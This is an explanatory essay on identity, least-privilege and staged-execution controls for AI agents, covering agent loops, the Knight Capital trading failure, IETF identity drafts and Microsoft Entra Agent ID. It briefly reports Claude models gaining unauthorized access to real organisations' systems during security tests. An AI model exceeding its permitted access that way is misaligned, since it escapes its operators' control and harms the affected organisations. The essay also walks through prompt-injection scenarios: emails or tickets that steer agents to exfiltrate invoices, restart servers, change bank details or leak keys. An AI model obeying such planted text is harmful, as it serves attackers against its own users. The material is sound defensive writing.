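# Agent identities, least-privilege permissions and staged execution: access controls for AI agents that act at machine speed

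## Why the speed of AI agents calls for controls outside the model

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it has finished a task. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like run commands on a computer, send email, change database records or pay suppliers. The agent needs no human input between steps, so it can take many actions before a person notices that the first was a mistake.

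Three controls from ordinary computer security limit in advance the damage an agent can do. A separate agent identity gives each agent its own identifier, credentials and named human owner, so that the people in charge can tell its actions from those of others and cut off that agent alone. Least privilege gives an agent only the rights its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Staged execution splits a high-consequence action into proposal, checks, approval, commit (when its effect becomes lasting or visible to others) and verification. The action waits at gates along the way until a rule, a program or a person lets it continue. All three controls work outside the language model, for reasons that depend on how agents run and how quickly people can stop them.

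### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's instruction with some other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the output is a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when an output contains no tool call.

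Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building kit describes a small job, fixing the failing tests in one file of a program. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of two files. On the third pass it requests an edit and another test run, which succeeds, and on the fourth it only writes a closing message. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds between a user's message and the reply.

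The model produces only text, and the program around it carries out the actions the model requests. Other software can therefore step in between a request and the action. Anthropic's kit lets developers add a "hook", a function of their own that runs before a tool call and can block it.

An agent that handles invoices in a company's accounting system is a *principal*, meaning any party (person, program or agent) that a system can recognise and grant rights to. When a request arrives, the accounting system first checks who is making it (*authentication*), then decides whether that party may do what it asks (*authorization*). The agent proves its identity with a *credential*, such as a key, a certificate or a token. An *access token* is a credential, usually short-lived, that specifies what its holder may do at a given service, such as read invoices but not pay them. The component outside the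 model that allows or blocks the request is the *enforcement point*.

*Prompt injection* makes authorization especially important here. In this attack, someone places text in an agent's input, and the agent follows it as if its user had asked. For example, an emailed invoice might include a line asking for the last ten invoices to be sent to an outside address. Authentication doesn't stop this, because the request really does come from the company's agent. A token that doesn't permit sending anything to outside addresses would block the request, because nothing in the email can change what the token permits.

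### Counting the actions before a stop

"Machine speed" sounds like a slogan, but one can put a number on it:

*actions completed before a stop = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke)*

Revoking an agent's access can itself take a while. Suppose an agent makes 5 calls a second, and someone takes six minutes to notice a fault, three to decide what to do and one to cut the agent off. The agent will have made 3,000 calls in those ten minutes. A clerk making the same mistake every thirty seconds would have made it 20 times.

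Halving the reaction time would still leave 1,500 actions, and people would have to notice, decide and revoke access within four seconds to keep the total to the clerk's 20. If the faulty calls are all deletions and the enforcement point refuses more than 20 deletions an hour without approval, the agent completes 20 and the other 2,980 requests fail, however long people take to react within that hour. A rule against deletions would reduce the number to zero. Slowing the agent to one call every ten seconds would allow 60, and the total would still depend on how fast people react.

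The rate of 5 a second is an assumption, and it may be too high for a single agent that waits for the model at every step. Anthropic's kit runs read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools one at a time if they change something. But a company may run many agents at once, and a single command can delete thousands of files, which the formula would count as one call. Models are also getting faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports output speeds up to 30 percent above the previous versions, with an optional mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. If text generation were the only bottleneck, that mode would raise the count from 3,000 actions to 7,500.

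### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock-market regulators made the same calculation years before there were AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. A two-minute delay in detecting the fault lets through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

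Something close to this happened on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still had Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that did this to another part of the program without testing Power Peg again.

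When trading opened, the eighth server therefore sent orders continuously. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The SEC's findings show each delay in the formula. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building at the open, but their monitoring tool displayed trades only after execution, raised no alarms and lagged under heavy volume. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a system, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which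 activated Power Peg on them too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. By the end the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The position grew by some $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, a connected limit would have tripped in about the first second and could have stopped the trading.

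Rule 15c3-5 requires such a connection. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) states that a broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders of an abnormal price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial checks under its direct and exclusive control. These requirements already applied to Knight in August 2012. Its staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

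Much of this also applies to agents. The arithmetic is the same, and so is the best place for a check, which is immediately before an action leaves the system. Knight had controls further upstream, but the fault arose after them. Limits on totals matter as well as limits on single actions, because a long run of ordinary-looking orders can ruin a firm. Whoever is trading should not be able to loosen the limits, so an agent should not have permission to edit its own permissions.

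Other parts of the Knight comparison apply poorly to AI agents. A program can check a stock order's price and size against numerical limits. An email or a change to source code has no comparable numbers to check, and a harmful one can look just like a useful one. Knight's router ran fixed code, so if a check had blocked its orders, it would have kept sending the same kind. According to Anthropic's documentation, when an agent's tool call is refused, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking one route may therefore lead the agent to try another. Also, nobody was writing messages to Knight's router to try to steer it, as people may do with an agent.

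### The argument, premise by premise

The case for outside controls has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them.
2. Instructions in a prompt influence a model without binding it.
3. People react too slowly to stop a fast agent by hand.
4. So the limits must sit where a system carries out the action.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* supports each of these premises. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this May 2026 guidance with five other agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency of the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But the guidance is not evidence for the premises, and some of them are better supported than others.

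Outsiders' ability to manipulate models is well documented, but how often they succeed depends heavily on the test. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), a judging model counted 19.6 percent of prompt-injection runs as successful attacks, averaged over many models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, and an attempt counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it. Success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time,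 and the figure reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt.

Newer models do much better, and this is the best evidence against the premise. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent, if the scenarios are treated as independent. And if the 2.0 percent held outside the test, an attacker who tried 15 times against each of 500 agents could expect to succeed against about ten. Successful manipulation would have to become much rarer still before an operator could ignore it, and even then agents would make ordinary mistakes. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise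 a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require restarts.

Written instructions are weak because of how the loop works. A rule such as "never delete customer records" enters the model as text, along with web pages, emails and tool results. Bolin explains that Codex labels each piece of text with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but greater weight does not guarantee that the model will comply. Codex also describes its sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run) in the prompt, but the sandbox itself enforces the restrictions. It covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions, so the company recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the kit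 inserts again with every request. Models follow instructions most of the time, but a rule that holds in 99.9 percent of calls still fails about three times in 3,000.

Some agents act too fast for people to react in time, but not all do. The agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and Knight's staff were watching their screens while the losses mounted. An agent that drafts one contract a day for a lawyer to read poses no such problem. Automatic monitoring can shorten detection from minutes to seconds, but at 5 calls a second some actions still get through. If the monitor can hold a call until it has finished checking, it has become an enforcement point itself. For some actions speed hardly matters, because a single wrong payment can be enough to cause the harm, and even an instant reaction would come after it.

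This conclusion holds only if every route to the action passes through the enforcement point and the agent cannot change or evade it. Barriers outside the model can also fail. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to three organisations' real systems. Even a working enforcement point lets through any harmful action that the agent is permitted to perform. Amanda Walker of Google described a similar danger when she called agents an insider-risk problem at machine speed, in a talk covered in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). An operator needs both outside controls, which limit the damage an agent can do, and a more robust model, which makes the agent less likely to reach that limit. *LivePI* (2026), another prompt-injection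 benchmark, supports this, because even the most resistant model it tested remained vulnerable to instructions in group chats and in links to code repositories.

### The agencies' advice and present use

The six agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature. They also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

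This advice seems inconsistent with the first sentence of the agencies' guidance, where they observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. Anthropic also credits its newest models with helping its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The agencies seem to expect many organisations to go further than they advise, since they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and an agent limited to low-risk tasks would seldom need it.

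The advice is also harder to follow than it looks, because the risk of a task depends on the agent's permissions. Sorting a mailbox is low-risk if the agent can only read and label messages. If it can also send and delete them, one planted email could cause it to email every customer in the address book.

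## What it takes to give each agent its own identity

To limit one agent to reading and labelling messages, a mail system must be able to tell that agent apart from everything else that connects to it. The agent therefore needs a unique identifier and a credential proving that the identifier belongs to the program presenting it. The organisation needs a way to check the agent's software before issuing the credential, and a way to renew the credential automatically. It also needs a registry of its agents, a named owner for each one, and a procedure for suspending or retiring them.

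Most of the technology needed to give each agent its own identity is older than AI agents. Companies already run many programs that send each other requests with no person present, and engineers call such a running program a *workload*. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as one more workload and combines existing standards into a model called an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. The six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. AIMS is a list of functions rather than a product, so a company can run it as one program or spread it over several. IDPro's *Assembly Required* similarly describes the contribution as tying together technologies that already existed.

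The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts expire after at most six months. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group adopted the draft, and by September 9, 2026 a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the July version by Kasselman and colleagues. AIMS is not yet a standard, and the rules in the July version may change.

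### From start-up to the first call

Under AIMS, each agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, a string written like a web address. It is unique within a *trust domain*, roughly the set of systems that rely on the same issuer of identities. The most established kind of identifier comes from SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. At a company called Acme, the invoice agent's identifier might be `spiffe://acme.example/agent/invoice-checker`. The identifier alone is only a name, and any program could claim it.

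Suppose Acme's deployment system starts the invoice agent at 9:00. The agent has no password or key yet, so it requests an identity from a provisioning service. The service gathers facts from the machine and the platform, such as the server the agent runs on, the system account that launched it and a digital fingerprint of its code. It then checks these facts against a rule Acme wrote in advance, which identifies code with this fingerprint, launched by the finance platform, as the invoice agent. Kasselman and colleagues call this step *posture assessment*. One signal may be enough for a harmless agent, while a riskier agent may need several independent signals, including evidence from security hardware. The outcome can also determine which identifier the agent gets and how long its credential lasts.

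If the facts match, the service supplies a fresh private key, which the program keeps secret, and a certificate. The certificate is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to the invoice checker. In this example, it expires at 10:00. At about 9:30 the program requests a new key and certificate, and the service repeats its checks. If someone has changed the code and the checks cover the change, renewal fails and the agent loses access when the old certificate expires. The program renews automatically, so nobody has to remember an expiry date, and a stolen key works only until its short-lived certificate expires.

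At 9:01 the agent makes its first call to the accounting system, over *mutual TLS*. Ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, usually proves only the server's identity. In mutual TLS both sides present certificates. The agent's program signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, and the accounting system verifies that signature with the public key in the certificate. It then checks the certificate's expiry time and the issuer's signature on it. Someone who had copied only the certificate could not connect, because signing the exchange requires the private key.

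The accounting system has now identified the caller, but it must still check whether the caller may read invoice 1042. AIMS handles this with access tokens from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting limited access. The agent gets its token from a separate authorization server, where it proves its identity with the same short-lived credentials, so it needs no stored password.

In many company networks, a proxy or gateway ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the accounting system, which then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. The agent can still prove its identity by signing each message, because the signature stays with the request through any number of proxies. It does this with a second kind of credential, the Workload Identity Token, which ties a public key to the agent's identifier, as the certificate does.

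WIMSE offers two ways to do this. With HTTP Message Signatures, the agent signs chosen parts of a web request, including a digest of its content, so a proxy cannot change the amount of a payment undetected. With a Workload Proof Token, the agent attaches a small signed note that names the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. Both need careful setup, because someone who captures a signed message may be able to send it again. The receiving system can guard against this by recording the unique numbers it has seen and refusing repeats. Signing the request target normally covers the path but not the server's name, so unless the agent signs that name too, a request meant for a test system might also work on the real one.

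### Why static keys fail, and why the model should see no keys

Many agents instead use an API key, a long string that a service accepts from anyone who has it (a *bearer* credential). Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern, a common practice that engineers should avoid. A key does not show which agent is calling, it often stays valid for a long time, and replacing it means finding every program that has a copy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that such keys tend to give access to everything a service offers, and that people often leave them readable in configuration files and logs.

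Some credentials that AIMS permits can still be stolen and used, such as the JWT-SVID, a SPIFFE format that is also a bearer token and is protected mainly by its short lifetime. Even a short-lived token would be an improvement for a company with old software. AIMS lets an agent exchange its main credential for a secondary one that an older system accepts, so the agent can still start without a permanent secret.

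Companies also keep using API keys for organisational reasons. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory IETF draft that the author's employer, Anthropic, does not endorse, describes a problem that many companies will recognise. On a platform where teams create an agent for each chat channel or code repository, the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use. Nobody issues separate credentials, so all the agents share one.

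Carleton proposes that an administrator register the platform's issuer once with each service. After that, the service accepts a new agent the first time the agent presents a statement signed by that issuer. Creating an agent requires no further registration, but the service depends heavily on the platform, because anyone who gained control of the issuer could sign statements for agents that never existed.

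AIMS also forbids giving the language model access to the credentials of the agent or its tools. A model can repeat text from its prompt, so if the prompt contained the agent's access key, an email asking the agent to include the key in a reply could succeed. The ban is practical because the model only has to request invoice 1042, and the program running the agent loop can add the signature afterwards.

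The ban is harder to keep when the agent can run commands. If the command tool can read the file that holds the private key, the model can use the tool to open the file, which puts the key into the prompt. The operator needs to keep the key out of the tools' reach, for instance in a separate process or a security chip that signs requests without revealing the key. This prevents theft of the key, but an attacker who steers the model can still get the program to sign a harmful request.

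### A registry, an owner and an end date

An investigator can't tell from an identifier such as `agent/7f3d9a2e` what the agent is for or who to contact about it. That information belongs in a registry, along with the agent's software and model versions, the systems it may use, and whether it is active, suspended or retired. AIMS has layers for identifiers, credentials, provisioning, authentication, authorization, monitoring, policy and compliance, but none for a registry or a human owner, so an organisation has to add both.

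An organization may be able to adapt a tool it already uses for staff accounts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, mentions SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems. With SCIM, one change in the registry can reach every service where the agent has an account, but SCIM does not handle authentication.

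In Enterprise Security Tech, a commentator named Surace responded to the security agencies' guidance on agents by calling for a human owner to sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can touch and which risks it may take. A name in a registry is not much use if that person has left the company. When an owner leaves, someone else should take over the agent, or the organisation should suspend it.

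To suspend an agent, the provisioning service stops renewing its credentials while the registry keeps its entry, so the owner can restore the agent after an investigation. Retirement is permanent, and in Carleton's design nobody may reuse the identifier. If Acme gave a retired agent's identifier to a new agent, the new agent could inherit any permissions that somebody had forgotten to remove, and the logs would mix the actions of both. Changing an agent's display name does not change its identifier. A retired agent's documents and other resources need a new owner, which Carleton leaves to other procedures.

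### What counts as one agent

All of this assumes someone has decided what the identifier refers to. It could be the language model, the deployed configuration (the program with its instructions, tools and chosen model), one running instance of that configuration, or a single task. Kasselman and colleagues attach it to the workload and want it to stay stable for as long as the workload identity lasts. This rules out the model, which AIMS treats as separate from the agent that calls it. But engineers can still define the boundary of a workload in more than one way.

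The choice matters a lot when an agent starts 50 sub-agents to process a pile of invoices, or when an operator replaces an agent's model overnight but keeps its name and job the same.

| What the identity refers to | An agent starts 50 sub-agents | The operator replaces the model overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All share one identity with every other agent on that model | The identity changes |
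| Deployed configuration | One identity if they all run the parent's configuration | The identity changes if the configuration includes the model |
| Running instance | 51 identities if each runs separately | The identity changes if the program has to restart |
| Task | One identity for the whole job, or one for each part | A task that continues past midnight keeps its identity |

If an agent and its 50 sub-agents share one identity, a hijacked sub-agent looks like the others in the accounting system's logs, and the only way to cut it off is to cut off all of them. Separate identities solve this, but a limit on each identity doesn't cap the group's total. If the accounting system allows each identity 20 deletions an hour without approval, the agent could delete another 1,000 records an hour through its sub-agents. The system needs to count the actions of the parent and its sub-agents together,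 so each sub-agent's credential should identify the parent that started it. Identity alone does not determine how much of the parent's authority a sub-agent should receive, which is a question of delegation.

Separate identities also have to correspond to something that the provisioning service can check. If the 50 sub-agents are 50 conversations with a model inside one program, they share its memory and can use the same key. The program could label each request with a different number, but nobody outside could verify the labels. Giving each sub-agent a separate container, an isolated environment with its own key, lets the service tell them apart. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company that responded to NIST's concept paper, similarly proposes assigning the identity to the environment in which the agent runs, together with the resources and capabilities that the environment provides.

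Replacing the model can change how an agent behaves without changing anything the provisioning service inspects. The identifier, program and owner stay the same, so the certificate renews as usual. But the owner approved the agent's permissions based on tests with the old model. Models differ in how well they resist prompt injection, so the replacement could raise the risk.

Giving the agent a new identifier for every model would force a fresh review, but it would also split the agent's history and require every service to grant its permissions again. It seems better to keep the identifier and record the model version as an attribute. The provisioning service could then refuse to renew the credential, or issue one with fewer rights, until the owner had approved the new model. AIMS allows this because posture assessment can determine whether to issue a credential and what attributes it carries.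 However, if an outside supplier runs the model, Acme can check the model name in its own settings but may have to rely on the supplier to say which model is actually running under that name.

For most company agents, the best stable identity is the deployed configuration, with the instance and task recorded beside it. Permissions and owners are usually assigned to a configuration, but an investigator also needs to know which instance acted and on which task. It may make sense to give a separate identity to an agent that exists for only one job and has its own environment and purpose.

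Microsoft also advises giving an agent a stable identity but temporary rights. NIST has left the matter open. In February, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or ephemeral (for example, dependent on the task), and whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. There may be no single answer, because "identity data" covers several things with different natural lifetimes. Acme's invoice checker might keep its identifier for a year, its model version for a month, its certificate for an hour and its right to open one particular invoice for a minute.

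The concept paper requested public comments on a possible demonstration project until April 2. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post drew on those comments and argued that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The guidelines apply to tokens generally, and *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking them. Booth (2026) and three colleagues published a second post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, on October 27.

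NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments. It still invites feedback on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The planned project would build example systems from commercial products and start with agents inside companies. Agents from untrusted outside sources, which are probably harder to identify, would be left for later.

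### Revoking access and stopping the agent

When Acme finds that its invoice agent is misbehaving, it can tell the provisioning service to issue nothing more. Credentials already in circulation keep working until they expire. In Carleton's design an agent first presents a signed statement, called an assertion, and receives an access token in return. The longest it can keep its access after retirement is therefore

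*remaining life of the assertion + life of the access token*

Carleton's example assertion lasts 300 seconds. If access tokens last ten minutes, an agent that obtained a new assertion just before it was retired could exchange it for a token just before the assertion expired, and so keep its access for up to 15 minutes. At 5 calls a second, that is up to 4,500 calls. A static key with no expiry date would keep working until someone cancelled it.

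Much shorter lifetimes make every agent depend on the issuer staying available. If credentials last five minutes and the issuer fails for ten, every agent stops. Agents with one-hour certificates that renew halfway through would have at least 30 minutes left when the outage began, so they might not be interrupted. Carleton advises making assertions as short-lived as availability allows.

A service can also check an agent's token with the authorization server on every call. This adds a query to each request, but the service can reject a revoked token immediately, unless it reuses earlier answers to save time. Many services skip the query and read a signed token directly. The signature remains valid after revocation, so they keep accepting the token until it expires.

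Push signals can close part of that gap. With the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, Acme can send a message such as "session revoked" or "risk level raised" to every service that has subscribed. Under AIMS, a service that receives one must stop using cached permissions and apply the change "without undue delay", though the July version sets no specific time limit. Subscription is optional, and suppliers that haven't subscribed won't receive these messages. Services should also close connections that are already open, because mutual TLS checks the certificate when a connection begins and a long-running connection may otherwise outlast the certificate.

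Disabling the account still does not stop the agent. Its program keeps running and the model keeps producing requests, some of which may use other credentials. The August post from NIST warns that even an agent with tight limits may find credentials that someone has left exposed. Stopping the agent completely therefore also requires ending the program, its sub-agents and its queued or scheduled jobs, and revoking any secondary credentials it obtained for older systems. The stop must also be recorded in the deployment system, because many such systems restart a failed program automatically. The restarted agent would run the approved code on an approved server, so it would pass its checks and receive a new certificate.

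OpenAI has built a switch of this kind for its own research. Its November 18, 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives a 35-second limit for halting a research job's model output. The system behind the switch, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, tracks training, evaluation and data-processing jobs that use models.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how the halt works. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs lose access to model output by default.

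The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the job. An agent making 5 calls a second could complete 175 in that time. Adding the nine minutes that people took to notice and decide in the earlier example brings the total to 2,875 calls instead of 3,000, so most of the benefit comes from linking the switch to automatic monitors. OpenAI's monitors can pause a job themselves. Halting the model's output does not undo or interrupt a command that a tool has already started, or cancel a token that a thief has copied, so an operator needs to revoke the job's access as well as stop it.

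### A hijacked agent still has a valid identity

Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to change the bank details on an invoice, and the agent follows it. The payment will go to a thief even though every identity control has worked. The agent's code has not changed, so it passes posture assessment. Its certificate is current, and mutual TLS succeeds. The signature on the request is genuine because the right program made it, and the log correctly records that the invoice checker changed the bank details.

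Enterprise Security Tech reports that the agencies' guidance describes the same danger, in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log. A separate identity does help Acme respond, because it can find every other change the agent made and suspend that agent without disturbing the others.

Preventing the change requires permissions and gates. Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that access decisions can depend on their source. A request to change bank details could then face stricter checks if it followed an email from outside the company than if it followed an instruction from Acme's staff.

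## How an agent identity differs from a shared service account

Acme could suspend its hijacked invoice agent without disturbing the others because that agent had an identity of its own. Many companies can't do this, because their agents share a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Sharing one saves work because an administrator sets it up once, and each new agent needs only a copy of the key.

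In practice, an agent reaches a company's systems in one of four ways. It may use a service account shared with other agents or one that only it uses. It may sign in as an employee, with that person's login or a clone of their account. Or it may have a dedicated agent identity, which the company's directory records as belonging to an agent.

| | Shared service account | Service account for one agent | A person's login | Dedicated agent identity |
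|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Any agent on the account may have acted | One agent, if somebody recorded which | The log shows the person | The log shows the agent and marks it as one |
| Reach of a compromise | Everything any of the agents may do | What one agent may do | Everything the person may do | What one agent may do, in most designs |
| Revocation | Stops every agent on the account | Stops one agent | Locks the person out too | Stops one agent |
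| Credential life | Often months or years | Varies, and long-lived keys are usually possible | Until the password changes or the session ends | Often a day or less, with automatic renewal |
| Ownership | Often nobody in particular | Whoever set it up, if they are still there | The person, who may not follow what the agent does | A named owner |
| Review | Hard, because nobody knows which agent needs which right | Possible, if someone remembers the account exists | Covers the person's job and ignores the agent's | Compares the agent's rights with its task |

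Having an agent use a person's login causes problems even when nobody attacks. Microsoft points out that an agent can't pass sign-in checks designed for people, such as a code sent to a phone, and that the routines for staff who join, move or leave may remove its access by mistake. Sharing a login also makes investigations harder. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that in most default logs, an agent's activity looks the same as a human's.

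A service account used by only one agent is much closer to a dedicated identity than a shared account is. Google Cloud says its agent identities differ from service accounts in that programs don't share them by default, other accounts can't impersonate them, and developers can't create long-lived keys for them. A disciplined team could follow the same rules with an ordinary service account, but the platform enforces them for a dedicated identity.

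### Four agents on one account

Suppose Acme's support department runs four agents. The ticket reader reads support tickets. The refund issuer reads orders and issues refunds, the record editor reads and changes customer records, and the server restarter reads server status and restarts servers. Together they need seven rights.

If the four agents share an account, it has to hold all seven rights, or at least one agent can't do its job. Each agent then holds seven rights, for a total of 28, when seven would be enough. The ticket reader has six that it never needs. If Acme adds a fifth agent to the account to export customer data, the ticket reader also gains the right to export it, even though nobody has changed the ticket reader.

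The ticket reader is also the easiest of the four to attack, since anyone who can write to Acme's support desk can put text into its prompt. A ticket might contain a hidden instruction to restart the main database server. The attack fails if the agent's program gives the model only a tool for reading tickets. But if the agent can run commands and those commands can read the key, a command can send the restart request directly. The server system identifies the account, confirms that it has permission to restart servers, and restarts the database.

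The log entry reads something like "03:12, support-agents, restart db-2". It would be identical if the agent that restarts servers had done a routine restart. Investigators can compare the time with each agent's own records, but those records wouldn't show the actions of a thief who had copied the key to another computer.

Acme can revoke the key, but that also stops refunds, record changes and legitimate restarts. The hijacked agent keeps working while someone decides whether to accept that outage. To restore service, Acme has to put a new key into all four programs, but one of them is still processing the malicious ticket and the log doesn't show which one.

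With separate identities, the same command carries the ticket reader's credential. The server system authenticates the ticket reader and refuses the restart, because that agent may only read tickets. The log records the refusal under the ticket reader's name. A restart request from a ticket reader warrants an urgent alert, even at night. Acme suspends that agent while the other three keep working.

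Separate accounts alone don't guarantee this result. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* distinguishes identity separation from permission separation and notes that people often confuse the two. If Acme gives all seven rights to each new identity, its logs and off switches improve, but the ticket reader can still restart servers. Separate identities also do little to prevent theft if all four keys are in a folder that every agent can read. And a hijacked ticket reader could still put a false refund request into a summary that the refund issuer acts on, which is a problem of delegation.

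### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Many companies keep their staff and software accounts in a directory called Entra ID. Its extension for agents, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on May 1, 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026).

An administrator creates a *blueprint*, a template for one kind of agent, and then creates agent identities from it. Acme's support department could have one blueprint and four agent identities, each with its own permissions. Each identity must have a *sponsor*, the person or group accountable for the agent's purpose. Microsoft uses "owner" only for the technical administrator. It recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that an agent is still needed, and it provides workflows that transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves.

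Sponsors have responsibility but little technical power. In roughly 460 tests of who could change what, Compass Security found that the only tested change sponsors could make was adding more sponsors. That seems a sensible default for a manager who may know the refund process well but know little about the directory. Blueprint owners could make every change Compass tried on a blueprint, including adding a credential.

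The audit log has an `agentType` field that marks entries involving an agent, and another field that links the agent to its blueprint. An agent's actions still appear among ordinary application events, so an investigator has to filter on `agentType` to find them. Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent, however, because Microsoft also says in its FAQ that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default, and advises administrators to look up the identifiers in log entries to see which belong to agents.

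An agent identity can have its own permissions or inherit them from the blueprint. All four agents inherit any permission that Acme makes inheritable on the blueprint and approves, so a broad set of inherited permissions would recreate some of the old account's unnecessary access. Administrators could easily miss that access. Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't appear when an administrator inspects the agent identity itself.

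Microsoft Entra blocks agent identities from holding some powerful permissions, but its block list has gaps. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, Entra blocked 97. One blocked permission lets its holder read and change every application in the directory, but Entra allowed a similarly named one that still lets an agent add credentials to applications.

### One credential behind many identities

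Microsoft's agent identities have no credentials of their own. The credential sits on the blueprint and serves every agent made from it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes the token exchange. To act as the ticket reader, the software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the ticket reader as its target. Entra returns an intermediate token, which the software exchanges for an access token that identifies the ticket reader. The logs show the ticket reader's name. Anyone with the credential can make the same two requests and name the server restarter instead.

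How much the agents still share therefore depends on whether the attacker gets the blueprint's credential. If a malicious ticket steers the model but can't reach that credential, the agent has only the ticket reader's token, and the server system refuses the restart as before. If the attacker steals the credential, all seven rights are available again, and the log may attribute the actions to whichever agent the attacker chose to imitate.

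If one agent misbehaves, Acme can disable its identity and leave the other three running. That isn't enough after a credential theft, because the thief can switch to another identity or, as Compass Security found, create a new one under the same blueprint that inherits its permissions. Acme would have to remove the stolen credential, or disable the blueprint and stop all four agents.

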